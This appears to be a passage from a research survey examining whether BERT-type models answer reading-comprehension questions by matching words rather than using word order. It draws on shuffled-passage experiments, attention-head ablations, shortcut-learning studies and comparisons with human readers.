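If a model favours options whose words are in the passage, adding the distractors' words to the passage should mislead it. Si and colleagues tested this by joining the question and all its distractors into one string, shuffling the words, and adding them to the end of an otherwise intact passage. They reshuffled any string that was still too close to its original order or contained a distractor verbatim, so the added text never stated a wrong answer.

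In one MCScript story, the narrator wakes at 7:00. The question is what time they wake up, and the options are "9:00 am" and "seven o'clock". The added string is "time in they 00 the wake What am morning up: 9?", which a person would ignore.

| Test questions | Chance | Original passage (%) | With the shuffled string (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest, 160 stories | 25.0 | 74.7 | 32.1 |
| MCTest, 500 stories | 25.0 | 69.3 | 31.6 |
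| RACE, middle school | 25.0 | 75.6 | 41.0 |
| RACE, high school | 25.0 | 64.7 | 34.5 |
| MCScript | 50.0 | 87.7 | 36.2 |
| MCScript2.0 | 50.0 | 83.9 | 41.2 |
| DREAM | 33.3 | 62.8 | 42.0 |

Both overlap rules predict a large fall in accuracy. In the bicycle example, the added string would give all three distractors an overlap of 100%, and the correct option would lose its lead. The string is also short, about 21 words for an average middle-school question in RACE, so the distractors' words are close to the question's words and a sliding window would contain both. The attack therefore supports the overlap explanation without favouring either rule.

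The added string probably lowers BERT's accuracy because it contains the wrong options' words, not just because it is gibberish. Si and colleagues did not report a test with unrelated shuffled words, which would settle the matter, but the full word shuffle offers a comparison. With the added string, BERT answers about 36% of all RACE test questions correctly. On another set of RACE questions, it scores 51.7% when the entire passage is gibberish and 41.0% with no passage. A small amount of scrambled text therefore does more harm than a whole scrambled passage when it contains the wrong options' words. On MCScript, the model chooses the wrong option on 64% of the questions, so the string is attracting it to the distractor and not just making it guess.

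Overlap does not determine every answer, though. On middle-school RACE, BERT still scores 16 points above chance once the passage contains every word of every distractor.

### Which words matter, and where they stand

Sugawara and colleagues measured how much accuracy depends on content words, such as "bus" and "broken", and how much on function words, such as "the" and "had". They replaced all the words of one kind in the passage with a marker for an unknown word. With only the content words left, BERT kept at least 90% of its score on each of the five multiple-choice datasets. On RACE, it scored 62.0% with only the content words and 43.2% with only the function words, which is barely more than it scored with no passage.

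BERT therefore depends on content words for nearly everything it gets from a RACE passage, which must be true if keyword overlap explains its answers. But the content words stayed in their original positions, so the result does not show that the model ignores their order. The bicycle sentence becomes "Ann lent Beth _ bicycle _ _ bus _ broken _", and a reader can still tell from this who lent the bicycle.

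A comparison with the full word shuffle suggests that word position matters. BERT scores 62.0% when the passage keeps only its content words, in their original positions, but 51.7% on the shuffled passage, which has the same content words plus the function words. If BERT only checked which words appear in the passage, it should score at least as high on the shuffled version.

When words are shuffled only within sentences, BERT scores 59.7% on RACE, between its scores on intact and fully shuffled passages. Keyword overlap with the whole passage cannot explain these differences, because it is the same in all three cases.

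The sliding window explains the order of the three scores well. An average RACE question has ten words and an average option five, so a typical window would be about 15 words long, close to the average passage sentence of about 16 tokens. Reordering words inside a sentence therefore leaves most of them within one window of each other, and reordering whole sentences changes even less. After a full word shuffle of an average passage, two words that shared a sentence fit into the same 15-word window only about 8% of the time.

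Using the question's words to find the relevant part of the passage is often not enough to answer the question. On RACE, BERT does about as badly when it gets only the sentences that share the most words with the question as when all the words in the passage are shuffled. The questions may need another sentence, or the relevant sentence may express the question's idea in different words.

### Matching words that are not the same

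Both rules count only identical words, but recognising related words often helps in answering exam questions. In the question about Chris Ulmer, neither rule would count "admiration" and "praises" as a match.

Sugawara and colleagues replaced words with numbered codes, which helps separate the effect of matching identical words from that of matching related ones. A repeated word keeps its number throughout a passage, and different forms of the same word, such as "is" and "are", share a number. A program that counts matching words would do just as well on the coded text, since it doesn't use the words' meanings. But BERT scores only about chance on the coded versions of RACE and MCTest (25.3% on MCTest).

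Sugawara and colleagues mention coding the passage and the question, and they probably coded the options too, because BERT scores 34.9% on RACE from readable options alone. If the options used the same codes as the passage, a sliding window would still answer more than half of the MCTest questions correctly. BERT did not learn to match codes even that well. It can match codes on SQuAD 1.1, so its failure on exam questions suggests that it does not rely mainly on exact matching there. It seems to need the word meanings it learned in pretraining.

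*DREAM* describes a rule that takes account of such similarities. It represents each word by a vector, with related words having similar vectors, and compares the average vector of an option, $\bar{o}_j$, with the average vector $\bar{p}_i$ of each stretch of the passage that has the same length:

$$cs_j = \max_i \cos(\bar{o}_j, \bar{p}_i).$$

The cosine is close to 1 when the two averages point in nearly the same direction. Word order does not affect an average, so this rule uses nearness and meaning but no grammar.

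### Word matching inside the network

A transformer is well suited to matching words. In the earlier formula for BERT's first layer, one part of the attention score for two tokens depends only on which words they are, regardless of their positions. Pham and colleagues searched RoBERTa-base for attention heads that match words. The model has 144 heads (separate sets of attention weights), 12 in each of its 12 layers.

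They used QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a SQuAD question. For 5,000 examples the model had classified correctly, they looked for the attention head that gave the most weight to pairs of similar words across the question and the sentence. Fifteen heads matched words this way regardless of order, and three of them did 87% of the matching. The same three heads also did most of the matching in models trained on three other sentence-pair tasks, which suggests that the ability comes from pretraining.

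Pham and colleagues then switched off all 15 heads. Accuracy on the 5,000 examples fell from 100% to 75.5%. Chance is 50%, so the model lost about half of its advantage over guessing. Switching off 15 randomly chosen heads lowered accuracy only to 97.0%.

One example shows that the model needs little beyond keyword matching. Given a sentence saying that Phillips managed Apollo from January 1964 until the first manned landing in July 1969, the model correctly predicts that the sentence answers a question about how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions. It is almost as confident (0.99) that the same sentence answers "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?"

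This is direct evidence that a fine-tuned model uses word matching. The match need not be exact, since the heads also pair "manage" with "managed". But in QNLI the model only has to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. In RACE it also has to choose among options that may all be about the right sentence, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on RACE.

For extractive tasks, Sen and Saffari found signs of matching in the models' answers. They ran each of their five models on all five test sets and compared the number of models that answered each question correctly with the question's overlap, meaning the share of its words that also occur in the passage. (By this measure "Who lent the bicycle?" scores 3/4 and "Why was a bicycle needed?" 2/5, although the first is the one that requires word order.)

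The more words an answerable question shared with the passage, the more models answered it correctly. This alone is weak evidence that the models rely on overlap, since questions that repeat the passage's wording are easier for any reader. But when unanswerable questions had more overlap, fewer models correctly declined to answer. Both results are what one would expect if the models treat overlap as a sign that an answer is present.

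### Why training favours matching

A model will learn to match words if doing so works often enough and is easy to learn. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested both conditions in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* by controlling how many training questions could be answered with a shortcut.

They built two datasets from SQuAD in which every question has an easy and a hard version. In one dataset, the easy version can be answered by matching words. For "Why do these defections occur?", the easy passage contains the sentence "Most of these defections occur because of economic or financial factors" and a paraphrase of it that uses "errors" instead of "defections". The hard passage contains only the paraphrase. They made the paraphrases by translating sentences from English to German to Chinese and back to English, and kept only those that contained at most a quarter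 of the question's main words.

In the other dataset, the shortcut is to look for the right type of answer. The question is a paraphrase, and the easy version of the passage omits every sentence that contains a competing answer of the same type. A model can then answer a "when" question by finding the only date.

The researchers trained BERT-base and BiDAF, an older network without BERT's pretraining, on mixtures in which 0% to 90% of the questions were easy. Both models did worse on hard questions as the share of easy training questions rose. On the dataset with answer types, BiDAF's F1 on hard questions fell from 69% when all its training questions were hard to 55% when 90% of them were easy.

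Some of that fall may instead come from having fewer hard questions to learn from. The training set was always the same size, so a set with 90% easy questions had only 10% hard ones. A test that added easy questions while keeping the number of hard ones fixed would show how much harm the easy ones do.

The evidence that shortcuts are easier to learn does not have this problem, because it comes from models trained on only one kind of question. On the same dataset, BERT took 250 steps to reach 90% F1 on its training questions when they were easy and 350 when they were hard. With part of its last layer blocked, BERT needed 96 working units to reach 91% on the easy questions and 384 on the hard ones.

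Lai, Zhang and colleagues explain the results by the order in which a model learns. Gradient descent changes the parameters in whatever direction reduces the total error fastest, and early in training that direction leads to the shortcut. If 90% of the training questions have a shortcut, the model soon gets most of them right, and the few remaining errors do little to make it learn anything harder. If only 10% have one, most questions still produce errors, so training continues to push the model towards recognising paraphrases. The training records fit this account, since the score on easy questions rose first in every mixture. With 10% easy questions, BERT answered the easy version of the "defections" question correctly by step 380 and the hard version only by step 630.

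RACE provides less training in exact word matching than SQuAD does. Crowd workers judged that word matching is enough to answer 29.4% of RACE's middle-school questions and 11.3% of its high-school questions, compared with 39.8% of SQuAD's. Training on RACE is therefore more likely than training on SQuAD to teach a model to match related words and to use other clues.

The wording of the options is one such clue. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, trained BERT and RoBERTa only on RACE questions that either of two shortcuts could solve. The first was to pick the option with the highest overlap with the passage and question, and the second was to pick the option containing "and". That word is the one most strongly linked to right answers in RACE, probably because of options such as "A, B and C". They then tested the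 models on questions where only one shortcut worked.

Early in training, the models did better on the questions that overlap could solve, but by the end they did better on those that the word "and" could solve. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that self-attention may let a pretrained model notice shared words from the start, whereas it takes hundreds of steps to learn that one particular word predicts the right answer. Because these training sets were artificial, we can't tell from this result how often a normally trained model uses each shortcut. But it does show that BERT doesn't always end up preferring overlap, even when overlap would give the right answer every time.

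### Which version fits best

The versions of the hypothesis make different predictions about RACE, where BERT scores 68.8% on intact passages:

| Change to the passage | BERT's accuracy (%) | Same words anywhere | Same words close together | Related words close together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-order shuffle | 66.8 | No change | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| Within-sentence shuffle | 59.7 | No change | Small fall | Small fall |
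| Full word shuffle | 51.7 | No change | Large fall | Large fall |
| Words replaced by codes | 26.1 | No change | No change | Fall to chance |

The results best fit the explanation that BERT matches each answer option to related words that are close together in the passage. This explains why BERT needs real words, why content words matter much more than function words, and why scattering a sentence's words does more harm than reordering them in place. It is also consistent with BERT keeping some accuracy after the full word shuffle. An option with many related words in the passage will still have a few of them near one another by chance, which gives it an advantage over an option with none.

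The support for this version is indirect because it comes from total scores. A more direct test would be to run the rule on the same shuffled passages as BERT and check whether the two choose the same wrong options. The explanation also has to allow for whatever BERT can answer from the question and options alone.

Even this version probably does not explain the whole 9-point loss from the within-sentence shuffle, because that shuffle leaves related words almost as close together as before. Part of the loss may occur because scrambled sentences are unfamiliar to the model. The rest would be accuracy that depends on word order within sentences, which no form of overlap can explain.

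## Can people answer from the same shuffled passages?

A correct answer from a shuffled passage suggests that a model works differently from people only if people couldn't have found the answer too. Si and colleagues assumed they couldn't, calling questions about shuffled passages unanswerable and writing that people "can only randomly guess" the answers. If that is right, a model that beats chance must be using something that people don't use. But if people also beat chance, the words of the passage may help any reader find the answer, even when shuffled.

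### The same 96 questions for students and models

Ma, Zou and Ding (2021), in *Analysis of Reading Comprehension Tasks based on passage structure attacks*, tested both people and models on 96 RACE passages at the level of China's university entrance exam. Each passage had one question, with sixteen questions of each of six types: main idea, best title, author's attitude, cause, factual detail and inference. For every version of the passages, they collected answers from 80 university students, native speakers of Chinese aged 20 to 28 who met a standard for English. The students had a time limit for each question. BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on RACE, answered the same questions. The questions and options stayed the same across all versions of the passages.

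| Passage (accuracy, %) | People | BERT | ALBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 83.4 | 70.8 | 84.4 | 80.2 |
| Paragraphs shuffled | 76.9 | 62.5 | 75.0 | 82.3 |
| Sentence-order shuffle | 76.7 | 64.6 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| Full word shuffle | 54.8 | 59.4 | 57.3 | 63.5 |
| Full word shuffle, inference questions only | 63 | 50.0 | 56.3 | 50.0 |

After the full word shuffle, people still answered more than half the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, but they found it much harder than normal reading. The number of questions that at least 80% of readers got right fell from 56 of 96 on intact passages to six after the shuffle.

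Reading in a foreign language does not seem to have held the students back on the intact passages. In a laboratory test by Berzak and colleagues, twelve students answered 82.2% of RACE's high-school questions correctly. Berzak and colleagues put the ceiling at about 86.4%, because many of the questions have no single right answer. Foreign-language readers may still be worse than native speakers at making sense of scrambled English, and more time might have helped the students, so people may be able to score higher than 54.8%.

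### How much can 96 questions show?

Ma and colleagues conclude that shuffling paragraphs or sentences has almost no effect on the models, while people depend on both. The test is too small to support this. If a model's true accuracy is $p$, its score on $n$ questions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which for $p = 0.7$ and $n = 96$ is 4.7 percentage points. RoBERTa's apparent gain from having its sentences shuffled, from 80.2% to 82.3%, is two questions. ALBERT lost nine questions when the paragraphs changed places but only one under the sentence-order shuffle, which reordered the paragraphs as well. More disorder is unlikely to have helped it, so a difference of eight questions is probably mostly noise.

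People lost a statistically significant 6.5 points when the paragraphs were out of order (p = 0.01). ALBERT lost 9.4 points and BERT lost 8.3, but neither loss was statistically significant (p = 0.21 and 0.19). The models' scores vary more from question to question because a model is either right or wrong on each one, while the human score averages many readers. The results therefore do not show that people depend more than these models on paragraph order. There is slightly better evidence that people depend more on sentence order, since they lost 6.7 points and the three models lost 1.7 on average.

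Ma and colleagues identified 37 questions that require a reader to combine several sentences. People lost about 7 points on these under either shuffle, hardly more than they lost on all 96 questions, even though one would expect the order of paragraphs and sentences to matter most for such questions.

"No effect" is too strong a conclusion, most clearly for BERT after the full word shuffle. This shuffle does lower BERT's accuracy, but Ma and colleagues' 96 questions were too few to detect the effect reliably. They measured a drop of 11.4 points, and because it was not significant (p = 0.147), they conclude that no shuffle has a significant effect on BERT's reading. Sugawara and colleagues' BERT lost 17.1 points under the same kind of shuffle on RACE's whole development set, where 4,887 questions give a standard error below one point.

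Shuffling the words lowered the students' accuracy by 28.6 points, compared with 27.1 for ALBERT, 16.7 for RoBERTa and 11.4 for BERT. ALBERT was about as sensitive to word order as the students were.

The inference questions are an exception to the models' lead on shuffled words. People got 63% of them right, or about ten of the sixteen, and the models got eight or nine, so people led by only one or two questions. Ma and colleagues suggest that test-taking strategy and outside knowledge helped people. Word order may also matter little for some of these questions. One asks what a set of advertisements is most probably advertising, which a reader can often tell from the vocabulary alone.

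On the same sixteen questions, people lost more accuracy when the options were long (a correlation of 0.58) and less when the question was long (−0.59). The models showed no such pattern. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that people turn to the question and options when the passage is unreadable. That is plausible, but sixteen questions are few for a correlation.

### Finding a reason and picking an option

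Sugawara and colleagues also compared people with BERT, and people appear to do much worse in their results. They sampled 20 questions from RACE and 20 from SQuAD 1.1, all of which BERT had answered correctly on intact passages. Annotators judged whether a person could still solve each question after a change to the passage.

| Change to the passage | SQuAD 1.1: solvable by people (%) | SQuAD 1.1: BERT (F1, %) | RACE: solvable by people (%) | RACE: BERT (accuracy, %) |
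|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content words only | 100 | 86.7 | 95 | 90 |
| Within-sentence shuffle | 70 | 70.5 | 75 | 85 |
| Full word shuffle | 40 | 53.3 | 30 | 75 |
| Words replaced by codes | 70 | 77.6 | 10 | 25 |

The large gap between BERT and people is on RACE after the full word shuffle, where people could solve only six of the questions. Sugawara and colleagues suspect that BERT exploits biases that people cannot easily detect, both in the options and in how the options relate to the passage. After the within-sentence shuffle, the gap is only two questions, so people can also answer most of the questions that BERT answers from scrambled sentences.

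The two human scores measure different things. Sugawara and colleagues counted a question as solvable only if someone could find a reasonable rationale for the answer in the text, while Ma and colleagues' readers only had to pick an option. The question about Chris Ulmer, the teacher who praises his students one by one, is unsolvable by Sugawara and colleagues' stricter standard because no sentence in the shuffled passage describes what he does. A reader who notices "admiration" and "individually" might still pick the right option, and Ma and colleagues would have counted that as correct.

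The choice of questions also favours BERT. If it could answer a question from the options alone, it answered correctly with the intact passage and still does however the passage is shuffled. The gap between BERT and people after the full word shuffle is much smaller on SQuAD, which has no options to guess from.

Guessing adds to the students' score but not to the annotators' judgments. The traditional way to remove it, as Frary describes in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, is to subtract a proportion of the wrong answers from the right ones. Someone who guesses blindly among four options is wrong three times for every time they are right, so every three wrong answers imply about one lucky right one. If $R$ is the share of right answers, $W$ the share of wrong ones and $m$ the number of options, then

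$$\text{corrected score} = R - \frac{W}{m-1}.$$

For the human readers in Ma and colleagues' study, the corrected score after the full word shuffle is $54.8 - 45.2/3 = 39.7\%$. The same correction lowers the models' scores to 45.8% for BERT, 43.1% for ALBERT and 51.4% for RoBERTa.

The formula assumes that people either know an answer or guess at random. Lord (1974) called this assumption "usually totally implausible" in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*. People who don't know an answer can often rule out an option or two. On the SAT, the American college admission test, undergraduates scored well above chance on reading questions with the passages deleted, according to *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*. On RACE, Berzak and colleagues' online participants got 37.8% of the high-school questions right without seeing the passage.

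Suppose, then, that readers find the answer to a share $k$ of the questions in the shuffled text and guess the rest with a success rate $g$. Their accuracy is $A = k + (1-k)g$, which gives

$$k = \frac{A-g}{1-g} = \frac{0.548-0.378}{1-0.378} = 0.27.$$

This is close to the 30% that Sugawara and colleagues found. The agreement is partly luck, since a share of 30% based on 20 questions has a standard error of about 10 points and the two studies used different questions. But the studies no longer conflict, because people may find a real reason for their answer in about three in ten shuffled passages and still answer more than half of the questions correctly.

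### Were the passages unanswerable?

Ma and colleagues present their result as a direct reply to Si and colleagues. They conclude that fully shuffling a passage's words does not make the questions unanswerable for people. Scoring above 25% would not show this, because people can do that without the passage. The right comparison is again the no-passage baseline, which Berzak and colleagues measured on high-school questions for both people and RoBERTa-large.

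| High-school RACE questions | People | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| No passage (Berzak and colleagues) | 37.8% | 47.3% |
| Full word shuffle (Ma and colleagues) | 54.8% | 63.5% |
| Intact passage (Ma and colleagues) | 83.4% | 80.2% |
| *Added by the shuffled passage* | 17.0 points | 16.2 points |
| *Added by restoring the order* | 28.6 points | 16.7 points |

By this estimate, the shuffled passage helps people about as much as it helps RoBERTa. RoBERTa's higher score on shuffled text would then come from guessing better without a passage. So the model may well reach 63.5% in a way that people wouldn't, but the difference seems to lie more in what it gets from the options than in how it uses the scrambled words.

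The table combines two experiments with different people and questions. The models may also differ, although their scores on intact high-school passages are similar (81.3% for Berzak and colleagues' RoBERTa). Ma and colleagues' university students may have been better at guessing than Berzak and colleagues' online participants, since people with higher verbal scores in the SAT study did better without the passages. Still, the shuffled text probably helped the students, because they seem unlikely to have guessed 55% of the answers correctly without it.

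Si and colleagues were therefore wrong to assume that people can't answer questions from shuffled passages. They also claimed that people could learn nothing about how to answer from shuffled training examples, which no one seems to have tested. Their finding that BERT learns a good deal from such examples holds whether or not people can, but it is weaker evidence that BERT answers differently from people if people can use the same passages.

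Equal gains from the shuffled text would not prove that people and models use it in the same way, because they might answer different questions correctly, as they do when they guess without a passage. On intact passages, they make similar mistakes. In OneStopQA, the distractor based on a misreading is the most common wrong choice for both people (10.3% of answers) and RoBERTa (8.9%). Comparing their wrong choices on shuffled passages would be more informative than comparing their overall accuracy again.

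### Scrambled sentences in the brain scanner

Other human tests of shuffled passages are hard to find. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022) reports that models kept reasonable accuracy on most tasks when the sentences and words of short stories were scrambled, but calls the effect on people "an open empirical question". *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) includes a human test, but participants put scrambled four-part expressions back in order rather than answering questions about them.

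Brain imaging offers some evidence of how people process scrambled text. In *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network*, Mollica, Siegelman and colleagues (2020) had 47 people read twelve-word sentences in a scanner, one word at a time. Some sentences had neighbouring words swapped up to seven times, as in "their last on they overwhelmed were day farewell by messages and gifts". Other people rated how natural the sentences were, and the average fell from about 6.3 out of 7 for normal sentences to about 2.0 after seven swaps. Yet the brain's language areas responded as strongly to the scrambled sentences as to normal ones.

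Mollica and colleagues explain this by the words that remain close together. For each pair of words within a four-word window, they calculated the pointwise mutual information,

$$\text{PMI}(w_i, w_j) = \log \frac{P(w_i, w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)},$$

which is high when two words occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. Swapping neighbours hardly changed the average. In a second experiment, they moved related words as far apart as the sentence allowed, which lowered the average, and the response fell to about the level for a list of unconnected words.

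The brain result looks much like BERT's result on RACE, where the model loses less accuracy when words move within a sentence than when they scatter across the passage. Pham and colleagues cited the brain result as an important similarity between people and language models.

A later study, *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network* (Kauf, Kim and colleagues, 2024), casts doubt on that similarity. Kauf and colleagues showed people the same kind of sentences one word at a time and let them drag the words into a better order as they read. People could repair much of the local scrambling, so the strong response may have been to the repaired sentence. To test this, Kauf and colleagues also used sentences in reverse order, which keeps all neighbouring words together but is hard to repair. The language areas responded about 67% as strongly to these as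 to normal sentences, compared with about 97% for grammatical nonsense.

Even when related words are close together, people's language areas engage fully only if they can also recover the grammar. For BERT on exam questions, having related words close together explains most of the results. Testing people and models on passages with every sentence reversed would show whether this difference also affects their answers. The brain studies cannot show that, because the people in the scanner only had to remember words, not answer questions about what they had read.

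Shuffling all the words of an exam passage moves related words much further apart than shuffling any of these twelve-word sentences did, and nobody could put them back in order within a time limit. On either account, the brain's language areas should respond weakly to such a passage. The students Ma and colleagues tested still got more than half of the answers right, so they were probably doing something closer to spotting keywords than to reading sentences.

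## What would a stable score show about comprehension, and what would it not?

The students who answered half the questions about scrambled passages had only the words to go on, but they presumably still use word order when they read a normal passage. A model whose accuracy stays stable when the passage is shuffled may do the same, so the score alone doesn't show how the model reads an intact passage.

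### What the shuffle test can prove

Sugawara and colleagues state the logic of their test as a rule. Let $x$ be a passage with its question, $y$ the correct answer, $f$ a model, and $\sigma$ a procedure that removes some feature of the passage, here its word order. Then

$$f(x) = y \ \text{ and } \ f(\sigma(x)) = y \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \text{ is solvable without word order.}$$

If even one model can still answer a question correctly when the passage is shuffled, then answering that question doesn't require the passage's original order. The model may still use that order when the passage is intact.

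The rule gives no general conclusion in any other case. If the model is right on the intact passage and wrong on the shuffled one, this model needed the original order to answer, but another model might not. Questions that the model gets wrong on the intact passage don't show whether the order is needed, so the test requires a reasonably accurate model.

The rule must also account for lucky guesses. If a model answers a set of questions correctly on intact passages but can only guess among four options once the passages are shuffled, it will still get about a quarter of them right, and the rule would wrongly count those as solvable without word order.

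Work on a related task shows that a model can use part of its input even when it could often answer without it. SNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs based on image captions, with the same three labels as MNLI ("follows", "contradicts" and "neither"). RoBERTa gets 70% right from the second sentence alone and 91% from both. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) chose 300 pairs that could be labelled from simple cues, and rewrote the first sentence of each so that the correct label changed. In one pair, the first sentence describes a girl walking an ox in a green field, and the second describes her riding it in a desert. The rewritten first sentence describes her on the ox in the Sahara.

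A model that used only the second sentence would have kept its old answers and got most of these pairs wrong. RoBERTa got 73% of them right on average, without any training on rewritten pairs. But it got only 42% of the pairs whose label changed from "neither" to "follows", so the cues still had some influence. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out more generally that success with part of the input shows that a cue exists, not that models use it.

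### Why a drop proves less than it seems

A large drop in score may come partly from the unfamiliarity of shuffled text, so it may be weaker evidence than it seems that the model had been reading the sentences. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) raise the same objection to testing a normally trained model on incomplete input in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*.

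Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, found a way to tell whether a model does worse on shuffled text because information is lost or because the form is unfamiliar. They fine-tuned BERT-base on the GLUE tasks and tested it on sentences with the words in random order. Then, without giving it access to the original sentences, they used a search program to rearrange the shuffled words into the order that GPT-2, a language model, rated most probable, and tested BERT again.

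| Task (accuracy, %) | Intact | Random order | Inferred order | Share of the drop recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 83.7 | 65.5 | 79.4 | 76% |
| QNLI (does the sentence answer the question?) | 90.7 | 74.8 | 86.4 | 73% |
| QQP (do two questions ask the same thing?) | 87.3 | 72.3 | 84.4 | 81% |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 91.9 | 80.7 | 86.0 | 47% |

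On three of these four tasks, at least 73% of the drop disappeared. The shuffled words contained most of the necessary information, but BERT could not use it in that form.

This explanation applies less well to long passages. Whitammer and colleagues measured how closely the inferred order matched the original, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. The score fell from 77 for Wikipedia sentences of five to nine words to 31 for sentences of 40 to 49. Such a search is unlikely to restore an exam passage of more than 300 words after a full word shuffle. The RACE results are consistent with this, since retraining recovered little of the drop.

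Even when a drop comes from lost information, the model may have been using a shortcut. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates this with a version of SNLI that has a code word added to each sentence. When the first sentence contains code word A, the label is "follows" if the second contains B, "neither" if it contains D, and "contradicts" if it contains F. Other combinations balance these, so a model that receives only one code word scores at chance, but a model that receives both can score 100% without understanding either sentence.

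They found a weaker version of the same problem in the real dataset, SNLI. BERT got 70.1% of the pairs right from the second sentence alone and 74.6% when they added the last noun of the first. The extra word let it solve 15% of the pairs it had missed. For example, the word "camera" was enough for it to judge that "The young boy is crying" contradicts the first sentence, apparently because children in the training captions smile at cameras.

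Shuffling can also break shortcuts, such as picking the date nearest to a church's name. A model that used this shortcut would lose accuracy after a full word shuffle even though it had never understood the sentence. A drop in accuracy can therefore show that word order affected the model's answers, but the model may have relied on something as simple as two words being next to each other.

### Four explanations of a stable score

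If accuracy holds up after a shuffle, there are at least four possible explanations, and they predict different results in further tests.

| Explanation | What the model does with intact text | What the model does with shuffled text | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model ignores order | Answers from the words | Answers from the words | It gives the same answer to both versions of an order-critical question |
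| The model falls back on words | Uses the order | Answers from the words | It gets both versions right when they are intact, and guesses when they are shuffled |
| The order was redundant | Either of the above | Answers from the words, as any good reader could | Its answers are most stable where the words alone determine the meaning |
| The model reconstructs the order | Uses the order | Infers the order, then uses it | Its accuracy depends on how easy the order is to infer, and restoring the order beforehand does not help |

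Redundancy is a property of the text, so it can be true together with any of the other three, which describe the model.

BERT-type models use word order on some tasks, as RoBERTa's high accuracy on PAWS shows. But Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, found evidence that even BERT without fine-tuning relies on the words themselves. They trained a small classifier to tell from BERT's vector for a noun whether the noun was the subject or the object of its verb. The word alone is usually enough to tell, since chefs chop and onions don't, so they also tested sentences with the two nouns swapped, such as "The onion chopped the chef".

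In BERT's early layers, the vectors mostly reflected a noun's usual role. In the later layers, the classifier could tell from the vector which role the noun had in that sentence, even though both versions of the sentence contained the same words. When the researchers scrambled the sentences slightly, moving no word more than two places, the classifier did about as well as chance on nouns in unusual roles but still did well on nouns in their usual ones. BERT's vectors therefore reflected word order, but this doesn't show that a model fine-tuned on RACE uses word order to choose an answer, since exam questions may rarely require it.

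### When is word order redundant?

In "The cat is chasing two balls", the words alone show who is chasing what. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, propose that models seem insensitive to order because many sentences are like this. They measure how much the shuffled words reveal about the original sentence. For a sentence $s$ and a shuffled version $t$, the pointwise mutual information is

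$$\text{pmi}(s;t) = \log_2 \frac{q(s \mid t)}{p(s)},$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability that a language model gives to the sentence in advance, and $q(s \mid t)$ is the probability that a second model gives to it after receiving the shuffled words. The average over all sentences and shuffles estimates the mutual information between shuffled and original text.

Suppose two sentences are equally probable in advance. The words of the first fit together in only one sensible way, so $q$ is close to 1. The second is "Ann lent Beth a bicycle". Its words make equally good sense with the names swapped, so $q$ is at most 1/2, and the value is one bit lower.

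To estimate $q$, Chen and colleagues trained a model to put the words of shuffled Wikipedia sentences back in order. They tested it on two kinds of artificial sentence. It restored 94.8% of sentences like "Sam throws the rock", where only Sam can throw, and 50.6% of sentences like "Sam beats John", about the rate expected by chance.

They then shuffled the inputs of seven tasks and recorded how often RoBERTa kept its correct answers. It nearly always kept them on SST-2 and on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, regardless of the mutual information. Its answers were much less stable on BoolQ and on COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, when the word order was hard to recover. On RTE, another test of whether a statement follows from a text, its answers were close to random for the sentences whose order was hardest to recover.

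Chen and colleagues call the overall effect strong, but the estimate is uncertain. The slope across tasks is 1.87, with an interval from −0.09 to 3.67, which just includes zero. The contrast between tasks is still informative for reading comprehension, because BoolQ, the only one of the seven that asks questions about a passage, is one of the two where recoverability mattered most.

The measure also describes whole sentences, but some questions, such as "Why was a bicycle needed?", need only part of one. A score can therefore be stable even when the passage's order is far from redundant, as long as the questions don't depend on that order.

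### Does the model put the words back in order?

A model that could internally restore the order of a shuffled passage would keep its accuracy and might still be reading the sentences. Sugawara and colleagues considered a version of this objection. In their version, if readers can guess the missing order and need it to answer, a correct answer does not show that order is unnecessary.

Annotators looked at 20 questions from SQuAD 1.1 and 20 from RACE, the same ones used to compare people with BERT. For each question, they judged whether a reader could guess the original order around the relevant text, and whether the answer depended on that order.

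When the researchers shuffled the words within each sentence, annotators could reconstruct the order for only one question, from RACE, and that question could be answered without it. For 70% of the questions on each dataset, the order was neither recoverable nor necessary. It was necessary but unrecoverable for 30% on SQuAD and 25% on RACE. By contrast, when the researchers deleted function words such as "the" and "had", annotators could guess the missing words for 55% of the SQuAD questions.

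Twenty questions per dataset is a small sample. Even if 14% of all questions had an order that was both recoverable and necessary, a sample of 20 would contain none of them about 5% of the time. People may also fail to recover an order that a program can find, as Whitammer and colleagues' search shows. But that search scored about 67 million arrangements for 2,416 newspaper sentences, or nearly 28,000 per sentence, whereas BERT processes each input once.

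A better argument against full reconstruction is that restoring the word order of shuffled sentences before BERT read them raised its accuracy on MNLI by 14 points. If BERT could already restore the order of a short sentence, this would have made no difference. BERT may still recover some structure, and some evidence from language inference supports this.

### The same score can hide different answers

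A model's accuracy before and after a shuffle does not determine how many of its answers stayed the same. If it gets a share $a$ of the questions right before the shuffle and $b$ after it, the share it gets right both times can be anywhere from $a + b - 1$ to the smaller of $a$ and $b$. BERT's accuracy on RACE was 68.8% before the shuffle and 51.7% after it, so it could have answered between 20.5% and 51.7% of the questions correctly both times, keeping between 30% and 75% of its original correct answers.

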